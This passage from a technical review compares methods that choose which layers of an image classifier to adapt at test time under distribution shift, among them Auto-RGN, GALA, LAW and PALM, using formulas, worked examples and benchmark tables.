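and the layer's score is the average over its weights. (The formula printed in the paper takes the mean and variance over weights instead of images, which doesn't match the description in the text.) Gradients of 3, 1, 3 and 1 on four images give a ratio of 4, while 3, −1, 3 and −1 give 0.25. Auto-SNR freezes every layer whose score falls below a threshold, which the user has to tune.

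| Shift | All layers | Auto-SNR | Auto-RGN | Best block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 79.9 | 80.9 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 50.7 | 49.9 | 51.2 | 51.6 |
| Living-17 | 92.8 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 93.2 |
| Entity-30 | 79.3 | 77.3 | 80.6 | 81.2 |
| CIFAR-Flip | 85.9 | 17.3 | 87.7 | 93.8 |
| Waterbirds | 88.0 | 86.3 | 88.0 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 82.2 | 78.5 | 82.2 | 86.2 |

Auto-RGN never does worse than retraining everything. On both corruption benchmarks, it recovers about half of the gain that tuning the best block has over retraining everything. It helps least where the last layer is the right choice, recovering under a quarter of that gain on CIFAR-Flip and none on Waterbirds or CelebA. Auto-SNR does worse than retraining everything on five of the seven shifts. Its 17.3% accuracy on CIFAR-Flip suggests that it froze weights the network needed to change to learn the new class numbers.

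Even on CIFAR-10-C, it isn't clear that Auto-RGN helps by finding the right layers, because the penalty on weight changes, which doesn't select layers, did about as well. On ImageNet-C, though, Auto-RGN beat that penalty by 2.4 points.

The better evidence that Auto-RGN can locate a fault comes from experiments in which Lee and colleagues deliberately damaged one part of a network. Auto-RGN gave the damaged part the highest learning rates, whichever part it was. Accuracy recovered to between 92.0% and 92.8%, compared with 87.8% to 92.0% for retraining the whole network. Auto-RGN works well when one part of the network is clearly at fault, but the effects of corrupted images aren't confined to one part.

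### GALA and the direction of updates

Without labels, the best block to adapt depends on the loss as well as the shift. In *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation*, Sahoo, ElAraby and colleagues (2024) adapted each of the four blocks of a ResNet-18 separately. They used DomainBed, a collection of datasets with 16 shifts, including from photographs to sketches and from some wildlife camera locations to others, but no artificial corruptions. They tried two losses. Pseudo-labelling trains the network on its own most likely answers, and SHOT rewards individually confident predictions that together cover many classes.

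The best block differed between shifts within the same dataset, even with the same classes. For six of the 16 shifts, it also changed with the loss. Each setting had only one run, so chance may explain some of these differences. Still, if the best block depended only on where the shift disrupts the network, changing the loss should not change it. Sahoo and colleagues find no general preference for early or late blocks.

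They then selected six shifts where the choice of block made a large difference. The table shows accuracy during adaptation, accuracy on new target images afterwards, and the accuracy lost on source images.

| Blocks adapted | During adaptation | New target images | Loss on source images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6 | 46.5 | 31.3 |
| Worst block | 43.5 | 38.7 | 39.9 |
| Best block | 64.1 | 63.9 | 28.7 |
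| Random block at each step | 53.1 | 49.1 | 13.1 |
| GALA | 59.4 | 58.0 | 9.3 |

The gap of 20.6 points between the best and worst blocks is larger than one should expect in general, because Sahoo and colleagues chose shifts where the blocks differed widely. They also used labels to identify the best and worst blocks afterwards. Their method, GALA (Gradient-Aligned Layer Adaptation), uses no labels and closes more than half of the gap between a random block and the best one.

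GALA looks at the direction of each layer's proposed update instead of only its size. Let D be the total change in a layer's weights since a reference point, and u the update that the loss now proposes. GALA computes the cosine of the angle between u and the total change that would result:

$$\cos\alpha=\frac{u\cdot(u+D)}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert u+D\rVert}$$

Suppose a layer has two weights and has moved by D = (3, 0) so far. An update of (1, 0) continues in the same direction and scores 1. A perpendicular update of (0, 1) scores 0.32, and an update of (−1, 0), in the opposite direction, scores −1. GALA updates only the layer with the highest score, and skips the step if no layer scores above 0.75. The idea is that useful updates keep pointing the same way, and that updates that keep changing direction are mostly noise.

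An update's size still has some influence on its score. A sideways update of (0, 6) in the same layer scores 0.89 and passes because it is large compared with the movement so far.

A layer that has already moved far could not easily change direction, for example when the corruption changes from fog to noise. GALA therefore moves the reference point to the current weights every 20 steps. This sets D to zero but leaves the weights unchanged, whereas the resets in MEMO restore the source weights. With D at zero, every layer scores 1 on the next step, so GALA updates them all once.

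Most of GALA's advantage seems to come from updating a single layer. GALA reached 68.6% accuracy on DomainBed, averaged over two networks and both losses. Removing the resets lowered this by only 0.2 points, and changing the threshold to 0.5 or 0.99 made almost no difference. But updating every layer that passed the threshold gave 66.5%, about the same as not adapting.

In the main DomainBed results, GALA averages 68.0%, compared with 66.4% without adaptation, 65.7% for Auto-RGN and 62.3% for updating all layers. Auto-RGN is slightly better than GALA on PACS in three of four settings. GALA leads mainly on two datasets where updating all layers hurts performance, so its strength is limiting adaptation when it would do harm.

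Sahoo and colleagues also tested GALA on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. Their results table is captioned "accuracy" but lists error rates. It gives 20.46 for GALA with SHOT on CIFAR-10-C, while the appendix gives that method's accuracy as 79.54%. Updating all layers gave errors of 89% on CIFAR-10-C and 97% on CIFAR-100-C, which means the network had collapsed.

### Learning rates from gradient size

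Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Layer-wise Auto-Weighting for Non-Stationary Test-Time Adaptation*, brought the large-gradient idea to unlabelled images. Their method, LAW, uses the network's most likely class in place of the correct label and computes the gradient of that class's log-probability. For each layer it adds up the squared gradients over all batches so far. This sum is the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the predictions respond to the weights. The square root of the trace gives the layer a weight w, and the layer's learning rate is

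$$\eta_l=\eta\left(\frac{w_l-w_{\min}}{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}\right)^{\tau}$$

The exponent τ controls how sharply LAW favours the layers with the highest weights. With τ = 1, layers with weights 2, 3 and 6 get 0%, 25% and 100% of the base rate η. With τ = 0.6, the layer with weight 3 gets 44%.

The best exponent τ differs between test sets. On CIFAR-100-C, τ = 0.6 gave the lowest error of the values tested. On CIFAR-10-C, it gave an error of 39.6%, compared with 15.7% for τ = 1. A user without labels can't run this comparison. In their survey of continual adaptation, Maharana and colleagues warn that such settings are hard to tune at test time and that gradients computed without labels can be very noisy.

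LAW's weights were concentrated in the early layers for defocus blur but spread more evenly over the network for Gaussian noise. This fits the labelled experiments, where retraining only block 1 worked well on most kinds of blur but did worse on Gaussian noise than retraining the whole network.

Maharana, Zhang and Guo (2024), in *PALM*, do nearly the opposite and adapt the layers with *small* gradients. They don't trust the network's guesses as labels, so they measure how far its predictions p are from a uniform distribution u, which gives every class the same probability:

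$$L=\text{KL}\bigl(p\,\Vert\,u\bigr),\qquad p=\text{softmax}(z/T)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions is zero when they are equal. Dividing the class scores z by a temperature T between 50 and 1,000 makes the predictions nearly uniform. PALM sums the absolute values of the gradient for each group of weights and freezes the group if the sum exceeds a threshold. The rationale is that a small gradient indicates an uncertain network that needs more adaptation.

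That explains why gradients might be smaller on a difficult batch than on an easy one, but not why one layer needs more adaptation than another on the same batch, because the uncertainty is a property of the whole network's prediction.

PALM then sets a separate learning rate for each weight it hasn't frozen. A weight's sensitivity S is the absolute value of the weight times its gradient, and Ŝ is a running average of S. The learning rate is proportional to |S − Ŝ|/Ŝ. If S jumps to 3 and Ŝ rises to 2, this factor is 0.5. If S equals Ŝ, the weight hardly moves. Dividing both S and Ŝ by ten leaves the factor unchanged, so it responds to recent changes in sensitivity, not to low sensitivity. Maharana and colleagues, however, describe the rule as giving less sensitive weights a higher rate.

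PALM generally adapted the early layers more and froze more of the late ones, at least for glass blur and snow, the two corruptions that Maharana and colleagues plot. They say this confirms that adapting the initial layers is enough for corrupted images. This is weak confirmation, because PALM sums the absolute values of a layer's gradients, and that sum tends to grow with the number of weights. Late layers have many more weights, so they are more likely to exceed the threshold and be frozen, whatever the corruption.

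The same bias would explain why, according to the survey, about 63% of the parameters that PALM selects are BN scales and shifts. These come in very small groups, which easily stay below the threshold. The 63% must be a share of parameter groups, since BN scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's weights and PALM updates between 4% and 17%.

### Do the rules contradict each other?

Auto-RGN and LAW favour large gradients and PALM favours small ones, but they compute the gradients from different losses. For one image, the gradient in layer l is

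$$\nabla_{\theta_l}L=J_l^{\top}s,\qquad s_k=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}$$

where J_l describes how the class scores respond to the layer's weights, and s is the slope of the loss with respect to those scores. Only s depends on the loss. The table compares its size for predictions between two classes. It also includes the entropy, the loss that Tent lowers. For PALM it gives the difference between the two scores, because at a high temperature the slope is proportional to that difference.

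| Prediction | LAW | PALM | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 1% | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.05 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

As the network becomes less certain, LAW's gradient grows and PALM's shrinks. This may be why PALM did worse when Maharana and colleagues computed its gradients from the network's guessed labels, as LAW does, but still selected layers with small gradients. The error rose from 15.5% to 17.9% on CIFAR-10-C and from 60.1% to 68.6% on ImageNet-C.

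The difference in losses doesn't settle which layers to adapt, though. The entries of s add up to zero, so for a single input with two classes, s is a multiple of (1, −1). Changing the loss then multiplies every layer's gradient by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. If LAW and PALM measured gradient size in the same way, the layer one favoured most would be the one the other favoured least. With more classes or whole batches, the rankings can differ, but they don't necessarily reverse.

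The rules can still agree because they treat layer size differently. Suppose an early layer has 100 weights with a gradient of 0.01 each, and a late layer has 1,600 weights with a gradient of 0.005 each. The absolute gradients sum to 1 in the early layer and 8 in the late one, so PALM with a threshold of 1 adapts the early layer and freezes the late one. Auto-RGN also ranks the early layer higher if the weights in both layers have about the same magnitude, since the early layer's gradient is then twice as large relative to its weights.

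LAW's published formula sums the squared gradients, which favours the late layer here, but according to the survey, LAW in practice averages them over a layer's weights, which favours the early one. The conflict is therefore real for layers of equal size, but may disappear in a convolutional network whose late layers are much larger. A transformer with equal-sized blocks would be a better test of which rule is right.

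*Hierarchical Adaptive networks with Task vectors for Test-Time Adaptation* (Ambekar, Hasny and colleagues, 2025) describes Hi-Vec, which also selects the smallest gradient, but to choose a classifier rather than which layers to adapt. Hi-Vec attaches several classifiers to the end of one network. The narrowest uses only the first eight of the final features, and the widest uses all of them. For each batch, Hi-Vec selects the classifier with the smallest entropy gradient, on the reasoning that it already fits the data and needs little change. It then updates that classifier together with the rest of the network.

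All these classifiers are at the same depth, so Hi-Vec's choices give no information about early versus late layers. A small entropy gradient is also ambiguous, because it occurs both when a classifier is certain and when it gives every class about the same probability. For a single image, the gradient's norm is the norm of the feature vector times the norm of s, which favors narrow classifiers. In the ablation on CIFAR-10-C with added outliers, Hi-Vec with selection alone reached 81.2% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for the method it was added to. But the ablation doesn't compare selection with using one fixed classifier, so the gain may come from having multiple classifiers.

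### Comparison with always adapting the first block

Maharana and colleagues also tested the simplest alternative, adapting only the first block every time. The table shows error rates for a 28-layer Wide ResNet, a ResNeXt-29 and a ResNet-50 on the 15 corruptions at the worst severity. Each network adapted to the corruptions one after another, without being reset to its source weights.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
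|---|---|---|---|
| BN re-estimation only | 20.4 | 35.4 | 68.6 |
| Tent | 20.7 | 60.9 | 62.6 |
| First block only | 18.6 | 32.0 | 65.5 |
| Auto-RGN | 18.1 | 33.2 | 62.2 |
| GALA with SHOT | 20.5 | 32.9 | – |
| LAW | 15.7 | 30.9 | 60.1 |
| PALM | 15.5 | 30.1 | 60.1 |

Auto-RGN is better than the fixed choice on two benchmarks and worse on the third. GALA is worse than the fixed choice on both CIFAR sets, and on CIFAR-10-C it does no better than re-estimation alone. Its large improvement there over updating all layers comes mostly from avoiding collapse.

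LAW and PALM have lower errors, but both also use a consistency loss, which trains the network to give the same answer for an image and an altered copy of it. Without this loss, LAW's errors were 17.2%, 32.3% and 62.4%, close to those of Auto-RGN. If Auto-RGN used only the entropy loss, as Park and colleagues' comparison with Tent suggests, most of LAW's advantage over Auto-RGN comes from the extra loss rather than a better choice of layers. Without the consistency loss, PALM's errors were 16.8%, 30.4% and 63.9%, below those from adapting the first block alone. But PALM used Adam and the first-block runs used SGD, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

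It is also unclear whether PALM improves on LAW. When Maharana and colleagues reran LAW, they got errors of 17.2% and 31.7% on the CIFAR sets and 61.0% on ImageNet-C, all higher than those Park and colleagues report. Against the original figures, PALM leads by 0.2 and 0.8 points on the CIFAR sets and ties on ImageNet-C. Two rules that use gradient size in conflicting ways thus perform almost equally well, so we can't tell from these results which one identifies the right layers.

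### Memory as a further criterion

On a phone or other small device, adapting the best layer may take more memory than is available. To compute the gradient of a layer's weights, the device has to store the layer's input, and early layers process large feature maps. In a ResNet-50, block 1 outputs about 800,000 numbers per image, eight times as many as block 4.

*SURGEON* (2025) discards part of the stored values in every layer, in proportions that depend on the importance of the layer's gradients and the memory its stored values occupy. The memory measure counts against early layers, so such a rule may keep less of an early layer's information even when adapting that layer would help most. Ranking the layers before deployment, as Rehan and colleagues did for FORGE, avoids repeating the selection on the device, but it relies on the ranking holding for untested corruptions.
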